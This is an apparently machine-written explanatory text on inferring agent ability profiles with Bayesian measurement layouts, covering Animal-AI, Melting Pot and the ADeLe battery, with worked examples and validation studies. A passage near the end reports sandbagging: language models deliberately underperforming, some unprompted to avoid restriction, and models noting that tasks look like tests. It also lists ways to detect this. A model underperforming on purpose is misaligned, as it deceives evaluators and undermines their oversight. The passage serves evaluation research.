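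Tešić and colleagues adapted the product rule for graded scores in a contest built on Melting Pot, a collection of simulated group games that test cooperation. They describe each game by seven demands, such as following a convention or reciprocating, which are either present or absent. The agent's partial performance on a demand is its probability of having the matching ability if the demand is present, and a "base chance", which is the same for all seven demands, if it is absent. The formula multiplies the seven partial performances to predict the agent's average score. In a game that makes none of these demands, a base chance of 0.9 therefore predicts an average score of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, although Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the agent's probability of success in such a game. The base chance is still useful for comparing agents.

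### From a profile to a prediction

The layout for the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics is small enough to work through by hand. Burden and colleagues selected 69 items that an agent can solve just by finding a reward and going to it. They fitted the layout to the results of 68 entrants without knowing how any of the entrants had been built.

| Quantity | Range | Starting assumption or formula |
|---|---|---|
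| Navigation ability | 0 to 5.3 | All values equally likely |
| Visual ability | 0 to 1.9 | All values equally likely |
| Side bias | Any value; positive means right | Bell curve, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Noise level | 0 to 1 | All values equally likely |
| Navigation performance | 0 to 1 | σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + side bias × side) |
| Visual performance | 0 to 1 | σ(visual ability − size demand) |
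| Chance of passing | 0 to 1 | (1 − noise) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise × (1 − average score) |

"Behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one to the side and 1 for one behind it, so a reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times its actual distance. "Side" is −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for the centre. The size demand is higher for smaller rewards.

The entrant Juohmaru passed 54% of the items, and its estimated parameters are a navigation ability of 2.50, a visual ability of 0.92 and a noise level of 0.26. Suppose a fairly large reward, with a size demand of 0.4, lies at a distance of 1.0, straight ahead so that side bias has no effect.

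- The navigation margin is 2.50 − 1.0 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.
- The visual margin is 0.92 − 0.4 = 0.52, and σ(0.52) ≈ 0.63.
- The product of the two is about 0.51.
- With noise, the chance of passing is 0.74 × 0.51 + 0.26 × 0.46 ≈ 0.50.

The prediction falls to 0.46 if the same reward is behind the agent, and to 0.20 if the reward is in front but at a distance of 4.0.

The 0.46 in the last step is one minus Juohmaru's average score. This is a strange target for noise, because it pulls the predicted pass rate towards the agent's usual failure rate. The choice makes little difference for an agent that passes about half of the items, but an agent that passes 90% of items and fails the rest at random would, at full noise, have a predicted pass rate of 10%. The noise level therefore cannot represent occasional random slips by a strong agent.

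The published formulas also cap the chance of passing too low to match the results. Visual ability cannot exceed 1.9, so even the largest reward gives a visual performance of at most σ(1.9), or 0.87, and the chance of passing cannot be much higher. Yet several entrants passed 99% of the items. Their visual ability estimates are about 1.85, close to the maximum, as one would expect if the cap were holding them down. A steeper curve or a wider range would probably fix this.

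### From results to a profile

The evaluator uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's profile from its results. The evaluator starts with a probability for each possible profile (the *prior*), multiplies it by the chance that an agent with that profile would have produced the observed result, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. These updated probabilities are called the *posterior*.

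A small invented example shows how this separates two explanations of a failure. An agent either has object permanence or lacks it, and its navigation is either good or poor. That makes four possible agents, each with a prior probability of 0.25. There are two kinds of item:

- In a control item, the reward stays in view. An agent with good navigation passes with a probability of 0.9, and one with poor navigation with a probability of 0.2.
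- In a hidden-object item, an agent with both abilities passes with a probability of 0.9, and any other agent with a probability of 0.1.

The agent fails a hidden-object item. The chance of this result is 0.1 if the agent has both abilities and 0.9 under each of the other three profiles. Multiplying by each profile's prior probability of 0.25 and rescaling gives 0.04 for the profile with both abilities and 0.32 for each of the others. Two of those three profiles lack object permanence, so the probability that the agent lacks it is now 0.64. The agent then passes a control item, and later another.

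| | Prior | After failing the hidden item | After passing one control | After passing two controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence, good navigation | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Object permanence, poor navigation | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| No object permanence, good navigation | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| No object permanence, poor navigation | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| **Probability of no object permanence** | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
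| **Probability of poor navigation** | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

After the first failure, poor navigation and a lack of object permanence are equally likely, and the agent's passes on the controls distinguish between them. If the agent had failed the first control instead, the probability of poor navigation would have risen to 0.94, and that of a lack of object permanence would have fallen back to 0.53.

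Showing that an agent lacks object permanence takes both repeated hidden-object failures and passed controls. Without controls, the probability that it lacks object permanence never rises above about 0.67, however many hidden-object items it fails, because poor navigation explains the failures equally well. After a single hidden-object failure, no number of passed controls raises the probability above 0.90, because even an agent with both abilities fails one hidden-object item in ten. A second hidden-object failure after the two passed controls raises the probability from 0.87 to 0.94.

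These calculations assume that, once the agent's abilities are known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. This is often false in real test batteries. If an agent avoids walls of a certain colour, it may fail ten hidden-object items for that one reason, but the calculation will count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. The 69 competition items are 23 tasks in three variants each, so they probably provide less information than 69 unrelated items would, and the posteriors may be too narrow.

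### Why real layouts need sampling

An ability can take any value in a range, so an evaluator cannot list every possible profile. A rough solution would be to try 100 values for each unknown quantity. The competition layout has four unknowns, which gives 100 million combinations, few enough for a computer to check. The O-PIAAGETS layout has nine, which gives 10¹⁸. At a million combinations a second, checking them all would take more than 30,000 years.

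Evaluators instead draw a random sample of profiles, in which more probable profiles appear more often. If 300 of 1,000 sampled profiles have a navigation ability above 3, the probability that the agent's ability is above 3 is about 30%. The standard technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, picks each new profile based only on the current one. The simplest versions wander at random, which is slow when there are many unknowns. A variant called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores the profiles faster by using the slope of the probability surface. It moves like a ball rolling over a landscape in which probable profiles lie in the valleys, but the evaluator has to choose how long each roll lasts. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) presents a method that sets this length automatically by ending each roll when it starts to double back.

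Burden and colleagues run this sampler in PyMC, a Python library for building Bayesian models (Abril-Pla, Andreani and colleagues, *PyMC*, 2023). The user writes down the priors and linking functions, and the software does the sampling. Because the sampler follows slopes, every formula has to be smooth. A designer who wants the weakest ability to determine the result therefore has to use a smooth approximation of the minimum.

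For each entrant, Burden and colleagues ran two chains of samples. They discarded the first 1,000 steps of each, which tuned the sampler, and kept the next 1,000. They ran everything on the free version of Google's online computing service, without a graphics processor. Tešić and colleagues ran four chains of 4,000 samples for each contest entry and checked that all four had settled on the same distribution. If chains with different starting points disagree, the sample is unreliable. Agreement means that the sampler has solved the model correctly, but the model itself may still be wrong.

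### How to read a posterior

A published profile usually gives the mean of each posterior and its standard deviation, or an interval that contains 94% or 95% of the probability. A wide posterior means that the results are compatible with very different levels of ability. According to Burden and colleagues, the cause is either too few items or a layout that leaves out an important ability or bias. They advise revising the layout until it explains the agent's behaviour reliably. But a narrow posterior does not guarantee that the estimate is right, because the layout may still leave out the true cause of the failures.

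It also helps to compare the posterior with the prior. If the two are almost the same, the estimate comes mostly from the starting assumptions. Prunty and colleagues measure the data's contribution with *contraction*, which is one minus the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. It is 0 when the data add nothing and approaches 1 when the data determine the answer.

Separate means and intervals can hide how two abilities are related. The first failure in the worked example was quite informative, because it raised the probability that the agent lacked object permanence, navigated poorly, or both to 0.96. Only the joint distribution shows this, since the separate probabilities of no object permanence and poor navigation were each 0.64.

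A prediction should also use the whole posterior. The calculation for Juohmaru used only the mean navigation ability, 2.50, and gave a navigation performance of 0.82 at a distance of 1.0. But the standard deviation is 1.08. If the ability were equally likely to be 1.42 or 3.58, performance at that distance would be 0.60 or 0.93, with an average of 0.77. The average is below 0.82 because the logistic curve flattens towards the top, so the lower ability lowers performance more than the higher one raises it. Averaging predictions over the sampled profiles avoids this error.

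In Prunty and colleagues' model, one agent's results show which of its abilities are stronger than others but not how high they are overall, however many items it takes. This is because adding 1 to all of the agent's abilities and subtracting 1 from the constant α leaves every prediction unchanged. The steepness of the curve causes a similar problem, since a dimension on which demands count for more can't be told apart from one on which the agent is less able. Prunty and colleagues fix the steepness and use a single α for all six language models they tested. This puts the models on a common scale, but each model's overall level then depends on which others are in the comparison. The competition layout avoids the problem because it has no such constant and measures its demands in physical units, but its designers had to decide in advance how steep the curve should be and that it should cross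 50% exactly where ability equals demand.

### The profiles of the 68 entrants

Entrants that passed almost everything have both abilities near the top of their ranges, and those that passed almost nothing have both near zero. The two abilities are correlated across entrants, and most of the interesting differences are among entrants with middling results. The table below gives means and standard deviations from Burden and colleagues' full results, which differ in places from the numbers in their text. The first row shows the prior, which uses no test results.

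| | Items passed | Navigation | Vision | Side bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 0.95 ± 0.55 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.50 ± 0.29 |
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.14 ± 0.85 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |
| Sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 | 0.01 ± 0.81 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Thursday | 30% | 0.71 ± 0.50 | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 1.14 ± 0.76 | 0.06 ± 0.06 |
| MadStorks | 28% | 0.39 ± 0.33 | 0.32 ± 0.27 | 0.19 ± 0.79 | 0.08 ± 0.06 |

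Burden and colleagues report that Juohmaru's failures are orderly and Sparklemotion's are scattered, as on the larger set of 99 items, and point to Sparklemotion's higher noise. But the noise levels are 0.31 for Sparklemotion and 0.26 for Juohmaru, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either. The difference is easier to see in the predictions. Moving a reward straight ahead with a size demand of 0.4 from a distance of 1.0 to 4.0 lowers Juohmaru's predicted chance of success from 0.50 to 0.20, but Sparklemotion's only from 0.33 to 0.21. Sparklemotion's profile describes an agent whose results hardly depend on distance over this range, which fits its scattered failures.

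Juohmaru's ability estimates are less informative than they look. Its mean abilities are almost the same as the prior means, and the contraction is about 0.50 for navigation and 0.36 for vision. These results could occur because Juohmaru has middling ability or because the data revealed very little about it. The posterior is narrower than the prior, so the 69 items ruled out some extreme values, but they did not locate Juohmaru's limits at all precisely.

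Thursday and MadStorks have almost the same success rate. Burden and colleagues explain that Thursday is the better navigator but loses the advantage because it tends to go right even when the reward is on the left. Consistent with this, Thursday's mean navigation performance for a reward one unit away is 0.65 when the reward is on the right and 0.16 when it is on the left. MadStorks's means are much closer together, at 0.34 and 0.26.

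However, the uncertainties are too large to establish this explanation. Thursday's side bias is 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and its lead over MadStorks in navigation is 0.32, while the standard deviations of their navigation estimates are 0.50 and 0.33. Side bias is poorly measured for the agents in general, with standard deviations mostly between 0.65 and 1.0, compared with 1.0 in the prior. Burden and colleagues also say that Koozyt_Hiperdyne has a strong left bias, but its estimate is −0.78 ± 0.98, which is compatible with no bias. A tester could settle the matter by giving each agent a few dozen pairs of mirror-image items.

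Eleven entrants each passed 26% of the items and have nearly identical profiles, with a mean rightward bias of about 0.7. They may have entered the same basic agent or learned the same simple routine.

### Predicting results the model has not seen

To test the profiles, Burden and colleagues hid a random 20% of the items, estimated each entrant's abilities from the rest and predicted its results on the hidden ones. Because the set is small, they repeated this 15 times and averaged the outcomes. They scored the predictions with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0 and lower scores are better. Always predicting Juohmaru's average of 54% would score about 0.25, the same as always predicting 50%.

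The profiles beat the averages for entrants that passed between 20% and 70% of the items, about half of all entrants. For an entrant that passes 99%, the average is already an excellent prediction, and the ceiling in the visual formula would put the layout at a further disadvantage. The test was also fairly easy because it didn't require predicting results on a new kind of task. Every task had three variants and the hidden items were chosen at random, so the model usually had the entrant's result on a closely related item.

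Layouts have had mixed results against other prediction methods. Tešić and colleagues compared theirs with three conventional models, including linear regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. These models predict scores directly from an item's demands, without estimating abilities. For most contest entries, the layout and all three models predicted better than a baseline that used the average score, but for several entries none did well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applied layouts to agents built on language models, in simulated social situations where participants' interests partly conflict. The layouts predicted about as well as linear regression but worse than XGBoost, and for some agents every method did worse than the baseline.

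An evaluator who only wants predictions for similar items may therefore be better off with XGBoost. Tešić and colleagues argue for layouts because conventional models do not measure abilities. XGBoost does not show how each feature affects the result, and a regression's coefficients change with the mix of items, whereas an ability should stay the same. Layouts should have the clearest advantage when the mix changes, but none of these comparisons tested that.

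Both studies published profiles only for agents whose results the layout could predict reasonably well. Tešić and colleagues required it to explain at least 25% of the variation in an agent's scores on held-out data, and the Concordia study required 35%. This rule sensibly keeps readers from relying on profiles that predict nothing. But for an agent that just meets the lower threshold, the layout still leaves 75% of the variation unexplained, and the rule excludes the agents whose behaviour evaluators understand least.

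## Checking whether an inferred profile is right

Nobody knows the true abilities of the 68 competition entrants, so there is nothing to compare their profiles with. Burden and colleagues therefore ran a second study on simulated agents, whose abilities they had set themselves.

### The blind test of 2023

The researchers split into two teams. Team A wrote 30 simulated agents and generated their results on the 2,188 items from O-PIAAGETS. Team B built the layout and inferred a profile for each agent. Both teams knew the test battery, but Team B didn't know how Team A had designed the agents or what kinds to expect. The researchers used simulated agents because a varied set of real agents with specific levels of each ability would be extremely hard to produce.

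The simulated agents never moved through an arena. Each was a rule that turned an item's features into a probability of passing. There were four types:

- Five *reference agents* had simple pass rates. One passed everything, for example, and another passed half of the items at random.
- Eleven *Achilles heel* agents had object permanence and one main weakness. One of them passed 95% of items without lava and 10% of items with it.
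- Twelve *context-specific* agents could do some types of task and not others.
- Two *fraudsters* lacked object permanence but went to where they had last seen the reward.

Team B's written descriptions of the agents were correct in about 75% of cases. The team got all five reference agents right and most of the Achilles heel agents. The researchers themselves judged how well the descriptions matched, and some of the matches were only partial.

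Team B also recorded whether it thought each agent had object permanence, which gives a stricter test. Of the 11 agents it said had object permanence, eight did, one had it only in the grid and chick tasks, and two were the fraudsters. Team B had low confidence about three agents that did have object permanence, one of them clumsy and the other two strongly biased to one side.

The accuracy of the numerical estimates depended heavily on whether the layout included the right features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error (root mean square) for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents that Team A had built using only features in the layout. If the true values were spread evenly over the scale, answering 0.5 every time would give an error of roughly 0.29, so 0.28 is poor and 0.13 is useful. Having the right features didn't improve every estimate. For the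 same 13 agents, the error for ramps was still 0.27, and the error for vision was 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the whole group.

### Why an average is a weak baseline

Team B also fitted the layout to 80% of the items and used it to predict the results on the rest. These predictions had a better Brier score than using the agent's average success rate as the prediction for 21 agents, an equal score for four and a worse one for five.

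An average assigns the same probability to every item because it contains no information about which ones the agent will fail. Its Brier score therefore can't be better than about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of items the agent passes. The agent that struggles with lava passed 53% of the items, so its average scored 0.250, while predictions from the layout scored 0.067. Someone who knew Team A's exact rule could expect a score of about 0.069, so the predictions from the layout were about as good as they could be.

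But anyone who had simply counted the agent's passes with and without lava would have been right too. One relevant feature is enough to beat the average by a wide margin, so the 21 wins are less impressive than they sound. The blind test included no other models that use the same item features, such as those Tešić and colleagues included for the Melting Pot contest.

Some of the ties and losses mean little. If an agent passes every item with the same probability, no method can be expected to beat its average. For the perfect agent, the average scored 0.000 and the layout 0.022, because a layout whose starting estimates are uncertain never becomes completely certain. The formulas also limit how confident its predictions can be, since even the perfect agent's estimated memory of 4.8 seconds implies only a 69% chance of remembering a reward for four seconds.

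The average had another advantage in this test because the hidden items came from the same mix as the others. Burden and colleagues expect that without the easy items, the layout would predict about as well as before and the average would do much worse. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

### When the diagnosis and the predictions disagree

The table below shows five of the agents. Lower Brier scores are better.

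| Agent | Team A's design | Team B's diagnosis | Layout's Brier score | Average's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Fails most items with lava | Trouble with lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| 8 | Fails most items with a very green wall | Slight trouble with lava | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| 12 | Passes 95% of items with the reward on the right, 30% on the left | Bias to the right | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| 15 | Goes to where it last saw the reward | High performer with object permanence | 0.026 | 0.007 |
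| 23 | Passes only basic and cup tasks | Low object permanence, trouble with platforms | 0.012 | 0.250 |

Team B diagnosed agent 12 correctly, but the layout predicted its results only slightly better than the average did. The diagnosis of agent 23 was wrong, yet the predictions of its results were almost perfect.

Agent 23's success depended on the type of task, which the layout did not include. Because the cup task had no platforms, the presence or absence of platforms could substitute for task type, so every prediction that relied on platforms was correct.

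Burden and colleagues describe agent 23 as having object permanence only in cup tasks, but its success rate suggests a different problem. Only 227 of the grid and chick items hide the reward, so an agent that failed just those would pass about 90% of the battery. Agent 23 passed 51%, so it must have failed hundreds of control items with the reward in plain view, which a lack of object permanence cannot explain. Given the data, trouble with platforms was a sensible guess. To test it, Team B would have needed a cup item with a platform. Agent 23 should fail such an item if platforms are the problem, but it would pass.

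Agent 8's performance also depended on something Team B had left out, the colour of the walls. Because the profile didn't include wall colour, some of the agent's failures appeared in it as a slight weakness with lava.

The estimates for agents 21 and 22 show a different problem. Both agents do well on basic and grid tasks and badly on the rest, but agent 22 is also erratic. On a scale from 0 to about 50, the object permanence estimate is 25 ± 23 for agent 21 and 2.1 ± 1.4 for agent 22. A standard deviation of 23 is larger than the prior's, which is 14, and is possible on this scale only if nearly all the sampled values are close to 0 or 50. The two sampling chains probably converged to opposite ends of the scale, so the mean of 25 is far from the values in either chain.

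Agent 22's estimate looks far more precise but is no better. The agent's estimated object permanence is close to zero, yet it passes 75% of the hidden grid items, which include the most demanding in the battery by the layout's measure.

### Agents that mimic an ability

The two fraudsters are the most serious failure, because Team B credited both with object permanence, the ability the battery was built to test. Agent 15 goes to the reward's last visible position, which works on every item except some chick tasks, so it passed 99% of the battery. Its object permanence estimate was 50 ± 1.5, almost identical to the perfect agent's. Agent 16 follows the same strategy less reliably, and Team B diagnosed it with a slight bias to the left.

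The 36 hidden chick items barely affect the total score, and the demand scale makes failures on them even harder to detect. A chick item has only one alternative hiding place, so it ranks among the least demanding tests of object permanence. A model in which more ability never lowers the chance of success can't explain an agent that succeeds with 11 alternative places but fails with one, so a handful of such failures will mostly count as noise.

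Giving the chick items more weight would increase the failures' influence on the profile, but the layout still couldn't represent their cause. Recording whether each item's reward is still where it was last visible would probably help more, because Agent 15's failures would then correspond to a single feature.

Team B could also have left all 36 chick items out of the fitting and predicted them afterwards. From the profile, the team would have predicted that agent 15 would pass nearly all of them, but the agent would have failed every one where its strategy leads into lava. A random fifth of the battery contains only about seven chick items among more than 400, so the same failures are hard to notice there.

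Something similar may have happened with real agents. The Melting Pot contest was meant to reward cooperation, but Tešić and colleagues found that the higher-scoring entries stood out mainly for doing well when the recorded cooperative demands were absent. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities to follow conventions and reciprocate. The contest's organisers separately reported that the winner used a hand-coded policy tailored to particular environments. Tešić and colleagues think other leading entries may also have specialised in situations where cooperation brought no advantage, though they add that these agents may simply have been more competent in general.

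### What the data cannot separate

Even a layout with every relevant feature can fail if the battery lacks the combinations of items needed to separate one ability from another. *Identifiability* is whether the data make that separation possible.

In the Melting Pot data, the demands for teaching and for sanctioning occurred in exactly the same scenarios. The demands for choosing partners, coping with time pressure and ostracising others also occurred in exactly the same scenarios as one another. Tešić and colleagues kept only one demand from each group. This was sensible, but it means that the ability called "teaching" in their profiles could just as well be called "sanctioning".

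Suppose they had kept both abilities, and an agent had scored 0.36 in these scenarios. The abilities could be 0.9 and 0.4, in either order, or 0.6 each, since each pair multiplies to 0.36. Running more episodes of the same scenarios would measure the 0.36 more precisely but wouldn't separate the two abilities, which would take a scenario that requires only one of them.

The trade-off between abilities and the constant α in Prunty and colleagues' model is another version of the problem. Two invented agents illustrate it.

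| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 | 5 |
| Object permanence | 1 | 3 |
| Constant α | 0 | −2 |
| Chance on a memory item with demand 2 | σ(0 + 3 − 2) = 73% | σ(−2 + 5 − 2) = 73% |
| Chance on an object permanence item with demand 2 | σ(0 + 1 − 2) = 27% | σ(−2 + 3 − 2) = 27% |

Q is two points better at everything, but its constant exactly cancels the difference, so items that require either ability can't distinguish the two agents. Their results show the *shape* of the profile, which is that memory is two points stronger than object permanence in both agents, but not its *level*, the average over all abilities. An item that required no ability would reveal α directly, but every item in Prunty and colleagues' battery requires some language.

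### The simulation with 20 agents

To measure how much this matters, Prunty and colleagues drew 20 simulated agents at random, each with known values for eight abilities, and generated their answers to the whole battery of about 19,500 questions. They then inferred the profiles with a separate α for each agent, with one α for all of them, and with the true α supplied.

| | Separate α | Shared α | True α supplied |
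|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between true and inferred shape | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between true and inferred level | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Pairs of agents ranked correctly for a job | 53% | 90% | 89% |

The method recovered the profile's shape equally well each time. With a separate α, though, its estimates of the level were little better than guessing, and so was its ranking of agents for a job, where guessing would order 50% of the pairs correctly.

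Sharing α fixes the problem only if the agents have the same α. Prunty and colleagues generated all the simulated agents' answers with one value, but α may differ between real systems. If a prompt format suits one model badly and lowers its score on every question, its true α is lower than the others'. Sharing α would then lower the estimates of all that model's abilities.

The abilities were also easier to separate in the simulation than in practice. Prunty and colleagues calculate how many independent dimensions the estimates contain, up to a maximum of eight. With a shared α, the average was 6.7 for the simulated agents and 5.2 for the six real language models.

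### Why simulated data cannot validate the model

In this simulation, the same model generated the answers and inferred the abilities, so a good result shows that the inference works *if* the model is right. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to test whether real systems combine abilities the way the model does.

The simulation was repeated with five settings of τ, which controls how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one, from full compensation to something close to the weakest ability deciding everything. Each run used the same setting to generate the answers and to infer the abilities. The average correlation between true and inferred abilities was between 0.79 and 0.85 for every setting. Since the five settings make incompatible assumptions about a system but passed the test about equally well, passing it doesn't help determine which assumption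 is true.

The main reason for choosing τ = 1 was that no ability was recovered too badly. Under full compensation, abilities that nearly every question requires were hard to estimate, and the correlation for "information integration and control" was 0.61, compared with 0.83 at τ = 1. This makes τ = 1 a convenient choice, but it is not evidence about how language models work.

A wrong choice can distort a profile considerably. Suppose an item requires two abilities, and the agent is 3 levels above the demand on one and 1 level below it on the other. If strengths fully compensate for weaknesses, the agent passes 73% of such items. An evaluator who assumes τ = 1 and already knows the level of the strong ability will conclude that the weak one is about 0.4 levels above the demand, an overestimate of 1.4 levels on a scale from 0 to 5.

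The 2023 blind test is better evidence on this point. Many of Team A's agents followed abrupt rules instead of the layout's smooth curves, and some depended on features that Team B had left out. We learn more from the resulting errors than we would have from a high correlation. However, Team A's rules gave each item its own probability of passing, whereas real agents tend to repeat the same mistake on similar items.

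### Does the score measure the ability it is named after?

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named for. A good fit cannot establish construct validity, as we saw with agent 23. An evaluator needs predictions that would probably fail if the label were wrong.

A good first check is to predict the agent's results on a new type of task. The evaluator fits the profile to some types of task and writes down predictions for another type before testing the agent on it. Most of the predictive tests described so far held back items at random, so a stand-in for the real cause, such as platforms, can still predict the results. In a new type of task, the stand-in is often no longer correlated with the real cause.

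Rival explanations should also predict different results on the new items, as they do on the cup and chick tasks. Testing a comparison agent that cannot have the ability, such as the rule-follower without memory, shows which pass rates can be reached without it and so are no evidence of it.

A set of items can rule out only the shortcuts the evaluator has listed, and somebody may always think of another. The conclusion may therefore be wrong if the agent used a shortcut that isn't on the list.

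Another check is to test groups whose abilities are already known. In the study by Voudouris and colleagues, the children's overall pass rate rose from 68% at age four to 86% at age seven, although there were only three seven-year-olds. Four-year-olds already have object permanence, so the battery evidently also measures something else that improves with age, perhaps skill with the controller.

The strongest test may be an intervention, in which the evaluator changes something about the agent, such as its training, and predicts which results will change. Dreamer 3, which had practised with visible rewards, did much better than Dreamer 1 on the visible grid items but hardly any better on the hidden ones. This suggests that the hidden items require something that practice with visible rewards does not provide. But this compares only two agents, and Dreamer 3 had trained for four times as long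 and was much worse at the basic tasks.

A cleaner experiment would erase the agent's memory at the moment the reward disappears. If the agent had been keeping track of the reward, it should fail the hidden items and still pass the visible ones. If it had been relying on a fixed habit, such as always turning left, its results should not change. This experiment would not expose agent 15, which also has to remember a location, so the chick task would still be needed.

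Evaluators can also look at what the agent did, not just whether it passed. Animal-AI records the agent's position at every step. An agent that climbs the wrong ramp and one that never reaches a ramp both fail, but only the first has made a choice that could be evidence about object permanence.

### Human labels for systems that are not human

Names like "memory" and "object permanence" come from the study of humans and other animals. Using them to describe a program encourages anthropomorphism, the mistake of assuming the program works as we do.

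Burden and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that they attribute human thought processes to machines. They say their method models what a task demands and makes no claim about how the system processes it internally. An agent's "memory" of three seconds means only that it starts to fail when a reward is out of sight for longer than that.

One objection that has not been fully answered is that people choose which demands to measure. They pick the features that make a task hard for humans or animals, but other features may make it hard for a machine. Prunty and colleagues accept that this applies to their own work, and give programming as an example. People rely on planning and practised routines to program, while language models often succeed through statistical pattern matching, so a list of the human demands may misdescribe what the model needs. Prunty and colleagues conclude that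 their framework cannot solve this problem by itself, and that someone has to compare its predictions with what happens when organisations use the systems.

Demands can also change with an agent's tools. Prunty and colleagues point out that a program that monitors things in the background effectively supplies object permanence. A language model with such a monitor does not have to keep track of what it cannot see, so a profile of the model alone would underestimate the combined system's abilities.

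The objection matters less for a demand such as distance to a reward, which is a physical quantity that any moving agent has to cover. A rating of how much "social cognition" a question requires depends much more on how people would answer the question.

### When a failure is not a lack of ability

A language model can fail an item that it is able to pass because the instructions are unclear, the required answer format is unusual, or it has too little space to work through the problem. GPT-4o, for example, did better on two Animal-AI levels once its instructions included a worked example. An evaluator who tries only one prompt therefore can't separate the model's ability from the effect of the prompt. A model that has memorised test items can also pass them without having the ability they test.

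A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In experiments since 2024, language models have lowered their scores on chosen topics when instructed to, while their results on other topics stayed normal. Some have done this without instruction, after reading that a high score would lead the developer to restrict them or remove a skill. The output of newer models also more often includes remarks that a task looks like a test, which makes it harder to assume they behave the same way outside tests.

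Statistical checks on the profile may not catch a model that performs below its ability. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 but answers as though its ability were 3, passing the easy items and missing the hard ones. Its results would fit the layout well, the posterior would be narrow and centred on 3, and its passes and failures would look the same as a weaker model's.

Clumsier attempts to underperform deliberately do leave detectable signs. A model that knows nothing gets about 25% on four-option questions, so a score far below that suggests it recognises the right answers and avoids them. Failing easy items while passing harder ones is also suspicious, although a feature missing from the layout can cause the same pattern. If a small amount of extra training raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. Evaluators can also vary the prompt or disguise the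 same problem as ordinary work. Until they have tried at least some of these checks, it is safer to read a low ability estimate as meaning that the model did not show the ability under the test conditions.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior is as wide as the prior, or wider | Uninformative items, or sampling chains that disagree | Plot each chain separately, then add items near the agent's limit |
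| Two demands nearly always occur together | The data cannot separate the two abilities | Build items that require one without the other |
| The agent fails easy items and passes hard ones | A missing feature, a shortcut or deliberate failure | Read through the failed items one by one |
| Predictions are good overall but bad for one small group of items | The agent mimics the ability | Score the predictions for each type of task |
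| The only predictive test used randomly chosen items | A stand-in may be doing the work | Hold back a whole type of task |
| The layout beats the average but no other method | One or two obvious features explain the gain | Compare it with a regression on the same features |
| A simple rule without the ability scores as well as the agent | The items do not require the ability | Add items that defeat the rule |
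| All the evidence for the model comes from data simulated with it | Nobody has tested its assumptions | Simulate with one model, infer with another, and compare both on real results |
| A report compares overall levels from separate analyses | The analyses have no common reference point | Compare shapes only, or fit all the agents together |
| Scores change with the prompt, or fall below chance | Poor elicitation or sandbagging | Try other prompts, a little training and less test-like settings |

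## Profiling language models by rating what each question demands

In a simulated arena, an evaluator can measure a task's demands directly, such as how far away a reward is or how long it stays hidden. A question about contract law or organic chemistry has no such measurements, so an evaluator who wants to profile a language model has to rate how much of each ability the question requires. Experts can rate a few hundred questions by hand, but common benchmarks contain many thousands.

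*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate what each question demands. The team wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, that describe what a question looks like at each level of a demand. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, then applied every rubric to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, including law-school admission tests, olympiad mathematics and puzzles about dates. The resulting battery is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Zhou and colleagues first described it in a preprint in March 2025. The *Nature* version, published a year later, adds checks with other raters and a study of benchmarks that are supposed to test reasoning.

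They started with 21,996 questions and removed those that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, subjective or paired with a wrong reference answer. They later removed questions where two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. The same two models graded all the answers, and a manual check of 100 gradings found 98 correct.

As with a measurement layout, a model's profile depends only on its own results. But the calculation is much simpler and gives one number per ability instead of a posterior distribution.

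### What the levels mean

Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, and "mind modelling and social cognition" (working out what other people think and feel). Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Each rubric runs from level 0 ("None") to level 5+ ("Very high") and has three example questions per level.

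In the Sally–Anne test from child psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This item may be at level 4 ("High") for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A level 4 item for logical reasoning gives four statements of the type "all A are B" and "no C are D" and asks what follows about the first and last groups; the correct answer is that nothing follows. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

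To make a 4 on one scale comparable with a 4 on another, Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to how many people could answer. A question is at level *l* if *l* is the lowest number for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would include someone who gets it right. (The published definition has "highest", but a larger group is always more likely to include such a person, so this must be a slip.) If a share *p* of people can answer, the condition is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(10^*l*) ≥ 0.95, which works out as follows:

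| Level | Share of people who can answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 26% to 95% |
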